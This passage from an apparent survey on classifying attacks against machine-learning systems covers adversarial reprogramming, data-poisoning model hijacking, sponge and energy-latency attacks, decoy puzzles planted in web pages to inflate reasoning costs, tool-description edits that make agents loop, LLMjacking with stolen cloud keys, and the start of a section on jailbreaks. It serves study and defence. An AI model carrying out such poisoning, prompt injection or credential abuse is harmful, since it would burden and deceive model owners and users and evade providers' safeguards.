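Here *y* is the right answer to the attacker's question, ℓ(*y*) is the label that stands for it, and Pr(ℓ(*y*) | *X*) is the probability the model assigns to that label. The first term falls from about 4.6 to about 0.1 as this probability rises from 0.01 to 0.9. The second term is a constant λ times the sum of the squares of the numbers in *W*, and it reduces overfitting. The attacker needs the network's parameters to calculate how each change to *W* would affect the result. Once the program exists, the attacker only has to paste it around each new image and look up the returned label on the list, so the owner's network does nearly all the computing.

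In the simplest test, Elsayed and colleagues made networks count squares. They drew pictures of 36 by 36 pixels, each with one to ten white squares placed at random on a grid of 16 positions. They put each picture in the middle of an image of 299 by 299 pixels, which left 88,105 pixels for the program. The target networks classified photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. The researchers arbitrarily assigned the first ten classes to the numbers one to ten, so "great white shark" meant three squares and "ostrich" meant ten. When a reprogrammed network returned "ostrich" for a picture of ten squares, the output was the correct count even though the label didn't describe the picture.

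They then tried the harder tasks of classifying handwritten digits from MNIST and small colour photographs from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes such as frogs and trucks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on images they had not used to find the program. The last column is for networks with the same design but random parameters.

| Network | Counting squares | MNIST digits | MNIST, pixels shuffled | CIFAR-10 photographs | MNIST digits, untrained network |
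|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 99.93 | 97.53 | 97.09 | 69.11 | 45.39 |
| Inception V4 | 99.99 | 96.46 | 97.15 | 66.83 | 18.61 |
| Inception-ResNet V2 | 99.94 | 97.44 | 96.83 | 67.19 | 11.35 |
| ResNet V2 152 | 97.63 | 95.34 | 96.91 | 62.10 | 10.32 |
| ResNet V2 101 | 98.43 | 96.64 | 96.78 | 63.01 | 17.56 |
| ResNet V2 50 | 99.66 | 94.96 | 97.17 | 58.58 | 93.25 |

Random guessing would score about 10 per cent on each of these tasks. The CIFAR-10 results are moderate, roughly what a plain fully connected network achieves.

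Elsayed and colleagues tested whether the networks classified digits only by reusing what they had learned from photographs, which also contain lines and curves. They shuffled the pixels of the digits, which destroys every line and curve. Accuracy hardly changed, and for four of the six networks it rose.

The researchers also attacked a network that had undergone adversarial training, a common defence against evasion that adds adversarial examples to the training data. Once reprogrammed, it classified digits with 97.52 per cent accuracy, compared with 97.53 per cent for the version without adversarial training. Adversarial training prepares a network for small changes to familiar pictures, but a program can be large and surround an unfamiliar picture. They could also shrink the program, make it nearly imperceptible, or hide both program and digit inside an ordinary photograph, with some loss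 of accuracy.

A linear model would resist the attack because its score is a weighted sum of the input's values, so a fixed program adds the same amount to every image's score. That can push the model towards one class, but it cannot change how the score depends on the image. Neural networks, however, contain nonlinear units. A common type, the ReLU, returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. If the program contributes a large negative number to such a unit, the unit returns zero whatever the image contains. A program can therefore determine which parts of a network respond to the image.

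### Random networks

Elsayed and colleagues concluded from the last column of the table that the task a network has learned is important for reprogramming. This surprised them because theory suggested that large random networks are rich enough to exploit, but they noted that the random parameters might simply have been badly scaled. In *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*, Englert and Lazić (2022) found a good deal of support for the scaling explanation.

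Their theory concerns networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU units. The attacker's task has two classes, which can be pictured as a black-and-white pattern and its negative. Each example is one of the two with a share of its pixels flipped at random, and the task gets harder as that share approaches a half. In a random network, some hidden units push the output towards the right class and others towards the wrong one. The proof constructs a program that leaves the helpful units unchanged and reduces the contribution of the unhelpful ones by adding a negative number to them.

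Such a program exists as long as the network has no more hidden units than input values. The program must satisfy one linear equation for each hidden unit, and each input value is an unknown. Two units and three input values, for instance, give two equations in three unknowns, which almost always have a solution when the weights are random. Englert and Lazić prove that, within limits on the network's width and the difficulty of the task, a large enough input can bring the expected accuracy as close to 100 per cent as one likes.

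Englert and Lazić also prove that training can protect a network. In their example, training inputs from the same class all point in broadly the same direction, and inputs from different classes are at right angles or further apart. With long enough training, every hidden unit that still matters lines up with one of two directions. Then, whichever way the attacker has assigned the two labels beforehand, there are tasks on which no program does much better than guessing when the input is large. This is a special case, and they left it to later work to test experimentally whether long training has the same effect on realistic networks.

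Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through them using averages recorded during training. In an untrained network, these layers hold default values and have no effect. To deal with the scaling problem, Englert and Lazić passed one batch of 50 random-noise images through each random network, so that the layers recorded usable averages, and then kept everything fixed. At one setting, the reprogrammed networks classified between 72.0 and 91.8 per cent of MNIST digits correctly. Inception V3 scored 90.2 per cent, twice its 2018 result, and the 101-layer ResNet rose from 17.56 to 90.9 per cent.

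The comparison is inexact because these figures come from blending a faint, enlarged digit into the program instead of placing a small one in the middle. Still, they make it hard to argue that reprogramming depends on knowledge from the original task. An owner therefore can't assume a model is safe just because its task is far from anything an attacker would want.

### Model hijacking

Reprogramming does not interfere with a model's training. In *Get a Model! Model Hijacking Attack Against Machine Learning Models*, Salem, Backes and Zhang (2021) achieved the same goal by poisoning the training data, an attack they called model hijacking. Their attacker needs no knowledge of the model but must be able to add examples to its training data, as a participant might when several parties train a model together.

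The attacker takes examples of their own task and gives each one a label from the owner's task. If the owner is training a classifier of everyday objects, every handwritten 0 might carry the label "airplane" and every 1 the label "automobile". The trained model can perform both tasks, and the attacker translates its labels back into digits. But an owner who looked through the training data would notice thousands of handwritten digits among the photographs, so Salem and colleagues trained a separate network to disguise them. It combines each example with an ordinary photograph, producing an image that looks like the photograph, with some visible artefacts, but has internal features closer to those of the hidden example. The attacker disguises later queries in the same way.

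The attack succeeds only if the model keeps its accuracy on the original task and performs the hidden task on disguised images. It should also do badly at the hidden task on undisguised images, so that nobody discovers that task by accident. Salem and colleagues tested the design with MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs that they sorted into eight classes by make-up, smile and open mouth.

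| Model's original task | Hidden task | Accuracy on the hidden task | Change in accuracy on the original task |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 objects | MNIST digits | 99% | −0.5 points |
| CelebA faces | MNIST digits | 99.5% | +1.2 points |
| CIFAR-10 objects | CelebA faces | 73.7% | −3.8 points |
| CelebA faces | CIFAR-10 objects | 56.8% or 58.6% | +3.8 points |

The paper is inconsistent about the last two rows. One passage gives the 73.7 per cent for the CelebA model, while the introduction and two later experiments give it for the CIFAR-10 model, as this table does. The figure for the opposite case also differs between the introduction and the results. Salem and colleagues attribute the gains in original accuracy to the extra data, which may have kept the CelebA model from overfitting.

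Accuracy on undisguised digits was about 10 per cent, the same as guessing, so casual testing was unlikely to reveal the second task. The task was easier to detect in the training data. To reach 73.7 per cent accuracy, the attacker added 40,000 disguised images to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, so about 44 per cent of the combined set came from the attacker. With 20,000 images, accuracy on the hidden task fell to 63.2 per cent. Digits were easier, and 10,000 images (17 per cent of the total) were enough for 99 per cent accuracy. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes, by contrast, needed only one per cent of the messages. An attacker who can supply nearly half of a training set could also carry out much simpler attacks.

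Salem and colleagues also tested a defence that passes every image through a network that removes noise. It cut the attack's success rate to 11.1 per cent for digits and 18.4 per cent for faces, close to random guessing. But it lowered accuracy on the original task by about 40 percentage points, too large a loss for practical use in that form.

The paper treats a backdoor as a special case of hijacking in which the hidden task is to give one fixed label to any input that contains the trigger. The comparison is useful for taxonomies because catalogues already have entries for backdoors. But a backdoor makes the model mislabel an input that someone cares about, such as a stop sign, whereas a hijacker uses the model's labels as a code for answers to the hidden task and wants those answers to be correct.

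### Text models and mismatched tasks

The original attack handled only images, and the hidden task could not have more classes than the original one. Later papers removed both limits. In *Two-in-One*, Si, Backes and colleagues (2023) hid classification tasks in models that generate text. A sentence usually has several acceptable translations, so the choice of words can encode information. The poisoned training examples had unaltered inputs, but their outputs favoured different sets of very common words depending on the hidden label. The attacker submits an ordinary sentence to the trained translator and counts the words from each set in the translation to find the hidden label.

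With this method, Si and colleagues made a translation model classify film reviews as positive or negative with 84.63 per cent success, and news articles by topic with 93.30 per cent. A summarisation model reached 89.79 and 92.44 per cent on two sets of reviews. The models still performed their original tasks about as well as before. The queries are ordinary text, so a filter for unusual inputs would not detect them.

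Zhang, Salem and colleagues (2024), in *Vera Verto*, hid text tasks in image classifiers by blending the features of each text into a picture. The hijacked classifiers sorted Chinese news articles into five topics with 94 to 95 per cent success, and assigned star ratings to Yelp reviews with 65 to 68 per cent. The classifiers' accuracy on images fell by less than two per cent. He, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CAMH*, designed a version of the attack for cases where the original and hidden tasks have different numbers of classes.

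### Hijacking without access to training

All these attacks require someone to tamper with training, but the attack in *SnatchML* (Ghorbel, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2024) does not. The attacker has at least one labelled example for each class of the second task, such as a passport photograph of each person to be identified. The attacker runs these reference images through the model and records the output scores, then compares each new image's scores with them and picks the closest match.

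Suppose an emotion-recognition model returns three scores for each photograph. It gives (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for a reference photograph of one person, (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) for a reference photograph of another, and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for a new photograph. The straight-line distance from the new scores to the first person's is about 0.14, and to the second person's about 0.71, so the attacker concludes that the new photograph shows the first person. An attacker who can see inside the model can compare its internal features instead, which often works better.

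Ghorbel and colleagues used emotion-recognition models to identify 40 people whose pictures the models had never seen. Two of the four models ranked the right person first more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 2.5 per cent by chance. Models that estimated age or ethnicity revealed a person's gender with only 53 to 63 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent by chance. A model trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays separated viral from bacterial cases with up to 78 per cent accuracy.

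The second task can involve a different kind of data. Heartbeat classifiers recognised spoken digits with 23 to 26 per cent accuracy, which is too low to be of much practical use but more than twice the rate of guessing. Ghorbel and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that large models have spare capacity and learn features that their own task does not need. In several tests, wider versions of a model were easier to hijack. The second is that even a random network tends to keep similar inputs close together, and the researchers found that one with random parameters sorted digits into visible clusters. This explanation fits the findings of Englert and Lazić, and it makes guessing a low baseline. If a random network can already separate the digits to some extent, the accuracy figures overstate how much the attacker gained from the victim's training.

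SnatchML also covers cases where the model's owner is the attacker. A company could buy an emotion-recognition system from a reputable vendor, show inspectors that nobody has altered it, and use its outputs to track members of a minority on the same camera feed. No outsider has attacked the system, and the people harmed are those in front of the camera. A taxonomy that classifies attacks by which property of the system they violate has no obvious place for these people.

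### Blame and computing costs

One harm that Salem and colleagues name is that the owner of a hijacked model could be blamed for what the attacker does with it. An attacker might turn a harmless public classifier into a service that recognises faces in pornographic films or guesses people's sexuality from their facial attributes, and the owner could appear to be offering that service. Si and colleagues imagine an attacker who uses a hijacked translation model to grade toxic writing and runs a public competition on it.

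The attack's stealth makes it harder to frame the model's owner in this way. Anybody who queries the model normally gets ordinary labels or translations. To show that it recognises faces in films, an accuser would have to produce the tool that disguises the images and the list that decodes the labels, and both point to somebody other than the owner. The owner might still get bad press and might find it hard to prove that the training data came from outside.

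The second harm is that the victim pays for somebody else's computing, a practice researchers call parasitic computing. The term comes from a 2001 experiment in which Barabási and colleagues made web servers do parts of a calculation without breaking into them. Every server uses a little arithmetic to check incoming messages for errors, and the researchers built their messages so that a message passed the check only if it contained a right answer to a logic problem. Elsayed and colleagues regard reprogramming as a form of parasitic computing that works through a neural network instead of a communication protocol.

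Salem and colleagues cite $0.11 to $2.44 an hour for hosting a model with Google in Europe. At those rates, a hijacker who would otherwise pay to host a model all year saves about $960 to $21,000. The owner probably loses less, because they would have paid to host the model anyway and the hijacker adds only the cost of extra queries. If the service charges for each query, the hijacker pays like any other customer and the owner may lose nothing.

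One can reasonably argue that these attacks pose little threat. Developers routinely adapt a model trained for one task to another, which they call transfer learning. Elsayed and colleagues distinguish reprogramming from transfer learning because transfer learning allows changes to the model's parameters, but that difference in technique does not make reprogramming hostile. Englert and Lazić list researchers who have used reprogramming to classify medical images, predict the toxicity of molecules and sort DNA sequences. Ghorbel and colleagues describe SnatchML as a form of transfer learning, and Zhang and colleagues note that a model's owner could use hijacking to fit several tasks into one model.

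The 2018 attack is also an inefficient way to obtain computation. An attacker who has the network's parameters can run the network at home. Finding the MNIST program for Inception V3 took 60,000 training steps with 400 images in each, or 24 million passes through the network, each of which also required calculating gradients. The attacker would have to submit at least 24 million digits to the victim's service before saving any computation. Englert and Lazić needed only 1.2 million passes to find each of their programs. This took between 30 and 90 minutes on a desktop computer with two graphics processors, but anyone with that computer could train a digit classifier from scratch.

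These objections weaken the claim about stolen computing more than the claim about forbidden uses. Companies often deploy models whose parameters are public, so an attacker could develop a program on a downloaded copy and use it on the hosted one. Tsai, Chen and Ho, whose project is among the benign ones that Englert and Lazić list, reprogrammed models whose parameters they could not see. A program has to be found only once, and other people can then use it. An attacker may also accept gaining little or no computing to avoid keeping an incriminating model on a machine at home. Still, the practical case for worry rests on hypothetical scenarios. The papers demonstrate what researchers could do to models they had trained or downloaded, and Ghorbel and colleagues tested only their own models on Amazon's service.

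### Finding a class for the goal

Within about a year and a half, reprogramming appeared in a taxonomy by researchers from Microsoft and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O’Brien and colleagues, 2019) lists it sixth among eleven kinds of deliberate attack. The paper cites the counting experiment, repeats the captcha scenario, and gives the type of compromise as "Integrity, Availability".

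That entry is hard to reconcile with the taxonomy's definitions. Siva Kumar and colleagues define integrity as assurance that only authorised parties can modify the system, and availability as assurance that authorised parties have access to it. An attacker who reprograms a model doesn't modify the system, and others can still use it unless the extra queries slow it down. In a separate column, the taxonomy lists reprogramming as an attack that doesn't violate the traditional notion of access or authorisation. Under a strict reading of the definitions, reprogramming would not count as a compromise.

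Two companion documents treat reprogramming differently. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* calls it "an abuse scenario" and says staff are more likely to disable the offender's account than to open a security incident, but rates its severity as important to critical, higher than for model stealing. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019), in a guide to ranking such flaws, also describe it as a matter for account takedown. Both documents give the example of a facial-recognition service with weak access controls that outsiders build into harmful apps, such as a deepfake generator. They do not necessarily need an adversarial program or any unusual input. As it moved from research paper to company guidance, the entry widened from a technique to almost any use the provider would not have allowed.

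The 2025 index by Vassilev and colleagues lists neither reprogramming nor hijacking. This is only weak evidence that they deliberately excluded the two attacks, since their taxonomy is not meant to be exhaustive and they counted more than 11,354 papers on adversarial machine learning since 2021. Their definition of an integrity violation may cover both attacks anyway. It requires interference that makes a predictive system "misperform against its intended objectives" and produce predictions that suit the adversary. A photograph classifier reprogrammed to count squares, which returns "ostrich" when there are ten, arguably does both. But its owner never intended it to count squares, so it is debatable whether it has failed at its objective.

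Hijacking fits integrity better because the attacker has altered what the model learned. Under Microsoft's definition, an outsider has modified the system without permission, and under NIST's, the method is a kind of poisoning. But this puts two attackers who both want free digit recognition from somebody else's classifier into different classes because only one of them tampered with training. A taxonomy that sorts attacks by goal should not separate them for that reason.

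"Theft of service", one of the exceptions that Howard and Longstaff raised, would keep them together under one heading. That heading could also include LLMjacking, in which criminals use stolen credentials to run hosted language models at the account holder's expense. But it covers only the second of the two harms, so it would leave out an attacker who pays for every query and uses the model for something the owner prohibits, as well as the company that misuses its own cameras.

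Another option is to add to the properties that security protects. Donn Parker, who studied computer crime, argued in the 1990s that confidentiality, integrity and availability were not enough, and proposed three more: possession or control, authenticity, and utility. If a thief takes a locked box of tapes and never opens it, the owner has lost possession of the data, although it remains secret. If an employee encrypts the only copy of a file and loses the key, the file is still available and intact but has lost its utility.

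Loss of utility does not describe these attacks, because Parker meant usefulness to the rightful owner, and a reprogrammed or hijacked model remains as useful to its owner as before, or nearly so. Loss of control fits better, since the owner still holds the model and can switch it off but no longer decides what it does. This stretches Parker's term, which mainly concerned who holds the information. In that original sense, it better suits model extraction, in which an outsider obtains a copy. This broader sense, however, applies equally to reprogramming, to hijacking by poisoning and to SnatchML when an outsider carries it out.

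Whether an owner has lost control over a model's use depends on what the owner permits, which an observer can't determine from the inputs and outputs. Placing the same program around the same image can be an attack on one service and a research project on another. Misuse is even harder to identify in a general-purpose language model, because users constantly give it new tasks, few of which its developer specifically planned. NIST's 2024 edition had an "abuse" category for generative systems repurposed by attackers, and the 2025 misuse category also covers only generative systems. The owner of an image classifier may also prohibit certain uses, but the index has no entry for a customer who gets around the prohibition.

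## Running up computing costs and stealing model access

Reprogramming or hijacking a classifier adds little to its owner's computing bill, because each of the attacker's queries takes about as much computing as anyone else's. In other attacks, the added cost is the main harm. Energy-latency attacks use a specially built input or a change to training to make each query consume more energy or take longer. In LLMjacking, a thief runs queries on someone else's account, and the account holder pays for them. Catalogues tend to class both as attacks on availability, although the service may never go down.

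### Why some inputs cost more

A model can need very different amounts of computation to process two inputs of the same length. Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) gave two reasons in *Sponge Examples*, one to do with text and the other with hardware.

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and does some computation for each. Common words are often a single token, but the model breaks unfamiliar ones into several. In the paper's example, the 16-letter word "Athazagoraphobia" becomes four tokens, and a single typing error raises that to seven. A string of the same length with a slash after every letter becomes 16. The length of the output can matter even more. A translation model writes one token at a time and stops only when it produces a marker for the end of the sentence, so an input that delays the marker adds many steps.

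Many units in a neural network output zero for a given input, and some specialised chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero. An attacker can look for inputs that produce few zeros, so that the chip skips less. Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025) point out in their survey, *Energy-Latency Attacks*, that this can never use more energy than running the network with nothing skipped, and that it works only on hardware that skips zeros. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in a later survey, *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, that ordinary graphics processors generally don't skip them.

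### Sponge examples

Shumailov and colleagues gave the name "sponge examples" to inputs designed to soak up as much energy or time as possible. To find them for language models, they used a genetic algorithm:

1. Start with a pool of random texts.
2. Run each text through the model and measure or estimate its cost.
3. Keep the most expensive tenth.
4. Make new texts by joining the left part of one survivor to the right part of another, change some words at random, and go back to step 2.

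An attacker who knows nothing about the model can run this procedure just by timing its responses. The researchers measured the results on an Intel Xeon server processor, a GeForce GTX 1080 Ti graphics card and a simulator of a specialised chip. The table shows energy use on the graphics card when the attacker could see inside the model.

| Task | Characters in the input | Ordinary text | Random characters | Sponge example |
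|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 15 | 2.9 J | 3.0 J | 3.2 J (1.1×) |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 50 | 3.4 J | 6.3 J | 7.0 J (2.1×) |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 50 | 6.0 J | 81.0 J | 159.9 J (26.6×) |
| Translating English to French | 15 | 9.5 J | 25.8 J | 41.0 J (4.3×) |
| Translating English to German (2016 model) | 15 | 8.6 J | 13.3 J | 238.7 J (27.8×) |

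Random characters also take more computation to process than ordinary text, so an attacker can do some damage without preparation. The effect was weaker on image models. Sponge examples were also much less effective on models they were not made for. Those made for the English-to-German translator multiplied its energy use by 34 to 41, depending on the hardware, but multiplied that of three other translators by only about 1.8 to 2.8.

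Shumailov and colleagues then attacked a commercial service, Microsoft Azure's translator, without knowing how it worked. They limited their inputs to 50 characters and sent one at a time. Response time rose from about 1 millisecond to as much as 6 seconds, a factor of 6,000, and some translations ran to thousands of characters. All four runs of the attack succeeded. The factor is so large partly because the baseline is so small, and Gu and colleagues warn that such ratios can have little practical effect. A six-second wait would annoy a user, but it isn't an outage, and the researchers did not try to cause one. They paid for their roughly 200,000 queries. Gu and colleagues also mention a later, failed attempt to reproduce the original sponge-example results.

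*Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) moved the attack to training. The attacker controls a few of the model's training updates, as an outside contractor might, and makes the model use more energy on every input. The owner then pays more to answer ordinary customers' queries, so filtering out unusual inputs does not help.

### From delay to failure

Gu and colleagues ask when a more expensive model becomes a failed system. Suppose one stage of a system normally takes a share *f* of the total time, and an attack makes that stage *A* times slower. If the stages run one after another, the whole system becomes slower by a factor of

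1 + *f*(*A* − 1)

A system might normally respond in 50 milliseconds and have a deadline of 100. If the attacked stage accounts for 10 per cent of the response time, the attacker has to slow that stage by a factor of more than 11 to make the system miss its deadline. Slowing it by a factor of ten would only raise the electricity bill.

Self-driving cars have less time to spare. An attack called SlowTrack overloads the tracking software, which follows objects from one camera frame to the next. It slowed tracking by a factor of 453.8 on average and the whole camera pipeline by 28.4, which implies that tracking normally took about 6 per cent of the pipeline's time. Gu and colleagues report a crash rate of about 95 per cent in SlowTrack's driving tests, against about 30 per cent for earlier attacks. "Availability" describes this harm well, since detecting a pedestrian too late can be as bad as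 not detecting them at all.

Shared systems can fail after a much smaller increase in demand. Some devices answer easy queries themselves and send uncertain ones to a larger model in the cloud. An attack called GateDrain made a device's model less confident, which raised the share of queries sent to the cloud from 46.3 to 99.9 per cent. Demand on the cloud only slightly more than doubled, but in a simulation where the cloud was already close to capacity, the 99th-percentile waiting time for other users' queries rose more than tenfold.

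The usual defence is to limit how much computation a single query can trigger. Kiribuchi and colleagues recommend ending the process with an error once it exceeds a set amount of time or energy. This caps resource use, but the user may get a partial answer or none. When defenders put limits on one system made of several models, it had to either slow almost to a halt or discard 96.7 per cent of its data. Gu and colleagues think a limit can turn an availability failure into a loss of usefulness or integrity. How an attack is classified may therefore depend on how the victim configured the system.

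### Reasoning models and agents

Reasoning models are more exposed to attacks that run up computing costs, because they write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. Providers generally charge for these reasoning tokens as output. Gu and colleagues describe ReasoningBomb, an attack whose prompts made such models produce 18,759 tokens on average. The headline figure of 286.7 is the ratio of output length to prompt length. The outputs were six to seven times as long as those for ordinary queries.

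If the provider charges by the token, an attacker who sends such a prompt pays for the extra tokens. *OverThink* (2025) presents a way to make somebody else pay. The attacker hides a decoy problem, such as a puzzle that takes many steps to solve, in a public web page. When an application reads the page to answer a user's question, its model works through the decoy, then answers the question correctly. The user sees nothing wrong except perhaps a delay. According to Gu and colleagues, the attack multiplied reasoning tokens by up to 46 with decoys usable on any page, and by up to 7.8 with decoys written for a particular page.

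The extra cost is

*n* × *t* × *p* × (*A* − 1)

where *n* is the number of affected queries, *t* the reasoning tokens each would normally use, *p* the price per token and *A* the amplification factor. *OverThink* gives a price of $270 per million output tokens for GPT-5.5 Pro, an OpenAI model. Suppose an application uses this model, a query normally takes 1,000 reasoning tokens, and 100 queries a day involve a page with a decoy.

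| Price per million tokens | Amplification | Normal cost per query | Cost under attack | Extra cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $270 | 46 | $0.27 | $12.42 | $1,215 |
| $270 | 7.8 | $0.27 | $2.11 | $184 |
| $1.50 | 46 | $0.0015 | $0.069 | $6.75 |

The last row uses the price *OverThink* gives for GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. The first row combines a very expensive model with the highest reported factor, so most victims would lose far less. A limit of 5,000 reasoning tokens per query would cut that row's loss to $108 a day, but it would also stop the model early on legitimate questions that needed more.

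Agents, which carry out tasks by calling tools and acting on the results, can repeat expensive steps many times. In an attack called Beyond Max Tokens, the attacker edits only the text that describes a tool to the agent. The new description leads the agent to make a long series of calls totaling more than 60,000 tokens. Gu and colleagues report that this multiplied the cost of a query by up to 658. The agent still completed its task, and prompt filters did not catch the attack. Another attack makes a guardrail, a model that checks other models' inputs for danger, reason at length. A single poisoned document can then delay every agent that relies on that guardrail.

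The motive for running up a victim's computing costs is less clear. The attacker gains no data or computing power, though a competitor or an extortionist might want to cause the loss. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, a paper on reporting security incidents, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) call these "sloth attacks" and cite Brachemi Meftah and colleagues' survey for them, although the survey uses the terms "energy-latency" and "sponge" attacks. Pustozerova and colleagues add that real attackers overwhelmingly prefer cheaper and more reliable methods, such as phishing and stolen credentials, and have not yet made large-scale use of attacks optimised against a particular model.

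### LLMjacking

Stolen credentials are the more common way of running up someone's AI bill. In May 2024, the cloud-security company Sysdig described one such case and named the attack "LLMjacking". *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) reports that the attackers broke into a system running an outdated version of Laravel, a framework for building websites, through a flaw with a 2021 catalogue number. They found credentials for the victim's cloud account there and used them to look for hosted models, including Anthropic's Claude. They also had a script that could check stolen credentials against ten AI services.

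The attackers tested the credentials by asking the model for a response of minus one token. A reply that the number was invalid meant that the credentials worked and the model was switched on, while a reply that access was denied meant that they were useless. The model wrote nothing in either case, so the test cost little and attracted little attention. The attackers also checked whether the account logged prompts and responses. They seem to have used a program called OAI Reverse Proxy, which passes many people's queries through a pool of accounts without showing them the credentials. Its developers say it will not use an Amazon key with logging turned on, for the sake of "privacy".

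Brucato concluded from the proxy that the attackers meant to sell access to other criminals while the account holder paid. He did not report any sales, so their profit is an inference, and he mentions extracting training data as another possible motive. The victim's loss is also an estimate. At the prices for Claude 2, Sysdig assumed an average of $0.016 per 1,000 tokens and a quota of 500,000 tokens a minute in each of four regions:

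500 × $0.016 × 60 × 24 × 4 = $46,080 a day

This figure is the most the attackers could have spent by using the full quota in all four regions around the clock. Nobody was billed that amount, and Sysdig sells software for detecting such intrusions. Its follow-up that September, *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking*, reported that requests in these attacks rose tenfold during July 2024 and that the number of internet addresses involved doubled over the first half of the year.

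By late 2026, actual bills had exceeded the worst case. Some victims faced more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day, according to *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026), which cites Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026). These victims included financial, retail, technology and transport companies in the Americas and the Asia-Pacific region. Google's report draws on investigations by Mandiant, its incident-response business. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) reports that some victims' losses reached $1 million before anyone cut off the access.

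The way stolen access was sold had also changed. Red Canary's *Cloud Service Hijacking*, a guide from another security company, describes a supply chain in which brokers sell stolen credentials to resellers, who sell access to the models. The resellers spread their traffic over several accounts so that customers don't notice when one victim cuts off the resellers' access. Google found underground markets for the credentials, and a service called Jet Night that offers unlimited use of AI models for about $60 a month. Google believes the service runs on stolen keys. One day's charges of $100,000 would equal the monthly fees of almost 1,700 such subscribers. Resellers can charge these prices only because they don't pay for the computing, so the victims probably lose much more than the thieves earn.

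### Four catalogues, four entries

In 2020, Shumailov and colleagues noted that NIST's draft taxonomy mentioned availability but gave no examples of attacks on it. The draft's successor, by Vassilev and colleagues, has a class for energy-latency attacks, but its index lists the class only for predictive systems. Yet some of the strongest early results came from attacks on translation models, which generate text. For generative systems, the index lists data poisoning, prompt injection and indirect prompt injection under availability. A decoy puzzle in a web page would probably count as indirect prompt injection, since the attacker places it in material that the model reads for someone else. A sponge example typed straight into a chatbot is harder to classify, because it may be gibberish with no instruction in it.

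MITRE's ATLAS has one technique for denying service and a separate one, Cost Harvesting, for sending useless or unusually expensive queries to raise the victim's costs. It also includes the Sysdig case as a case study. OWASP's 2023 list for language-model applications had an entry called Model Denial of Service. The 2025 list replaced it with Unbounded Consumption, which also covers runaway bills and the copying of a model through queries. The entry groups these threats by the control the developer has failed to provide, an effective limit on use. This helps developers, who can address several threats by setting limits, but it puts attackers with very different goals under one heading.

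ATT&CK, MITRE's general catalogue of intrusions, names LLMjacking under Cloud Service Hijacking, a subdivision of *Resource Hijacking* (2024) that also covers criminals who send spam through a victim's email or text-message service. MITRE lists the type of impact as availability because the victim may face large costs, use up its quotas or suffer other disruption.

| Entry | Expensive inputs | Use of a stolen account |
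|---|---|---|
| NIST: energy-latency | Yes, for predictive systems | No |
| ATLAS: Cost Harvesting | Yes | In a separate case study |
| OWASP: Unbounded Consumption | Yes | Only indirectly, since a thief with the cloud key can bypass the application and its limits |
| ATT&CK: Cloud Service Hijacking | No | Yes |

MITRE created the ATT&CK entry on 25 September 2024, less than five months after Sysdig's report. The entry fit under a broader technique that already covered intruders who use a victim's machines for their own work, such as mining cryptocurrency. ATT&CK records what intruders have been seen to do, so one well-documented case was enough for a new entry. MITRE did not have to decide what counts as an attack on a model, because the thieves attacked a website and an account, and the model worked as its developer intended.

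For the same reason, the case falls outside NIST's taxonomy, which leaves attacks on hosting platforms to conventional cybersecurity. Vassilev and colleagues define their field as the study of attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning, whereas a stolen key works on a language model just as it would on a database. The remedies are also conventional. Brucato recommends fixing known flaws, storing credentials safely and giving each account only the permissions it needs. Red Canary adds that a company that doesn't use hosted models can block them for all its accounts. But MITRE says preventive controls cannot easily stop this kind of abuse, because it relies on the normal features of the service.

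NIST's boundary avoids duplicating work that others already do well. The drawback is that a company using only the AI taxonomy would find an entry for sponge examples, which criminals have hardly used, but none for the theft of model access, which has cost some victims $1 million.

LLMjacking fits poorly under NIST's definition of an availability attack, which is deliberate interference to disrupt other people's access. The argument for the "availability" label is that quotas and budgets are limited. If thieves use up the quota, the account holder's own applications stop working, and they may also stop if the account holder cancels the stolen key in a hurry. But the thieves don't intend this disruption. They are selling access to the model, so they would lose customers in an outage, and a victim who noticed one would probably shut them out. Unlike attackers who send sponge examples to strain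 a system, they need it to run smoothly for as long as possible. Howard and Longstaff had already set apart intruders who steal resources without degrading anyone's service, and parasitic computing is hard to classify for the same reason.

The label also doesn't describe what the buyers do with the models. Red Canary reports that resellers often deliver illicit content, and the prompts that produce it reach the provider under the victim's name. Buyers of such content may care less about cheap computing than about using an account that nobody can trace to them.

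## Getting forbidden outputs from generative models

A stolen account hides who is using a language model, but a buyer who wants illicit content may still have to get past the model's refusals. Developers train chatbots to refuse some requests, such as those for malware. The usual way around a refusal is a jailbreak, a prompt that makes a model produce what its developers trained or instructed it to refuse. People using their own accounts write jailbreaks too.

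Suppose a fraudster asks a chatbot for an email that tricks a company's staff into giving up their passwords. The model refuses, the fraudster rewords the request, and the model writes the email. It is hard to say which security property the fraudster has violated. The service still runs normally, so availability is intact. The fraudster has learned nothing about the model's parameters, training data or system prompt, and the email contains no secrets, so confidentiality is intact. Integrity comes closest, but nobody has altered the model, and the email may be exactly what the fraudster asked for.

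Jailbreaks also change the roles of the people involved. A spam filter protects its user from spammers. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, and the victims are the staff who receive the email and may never have used the chatbot. Indirect prompt injection, where someone other than the user supplies the instructions, is closer to the spam case because the user is often the victim.

### Why refusals fail

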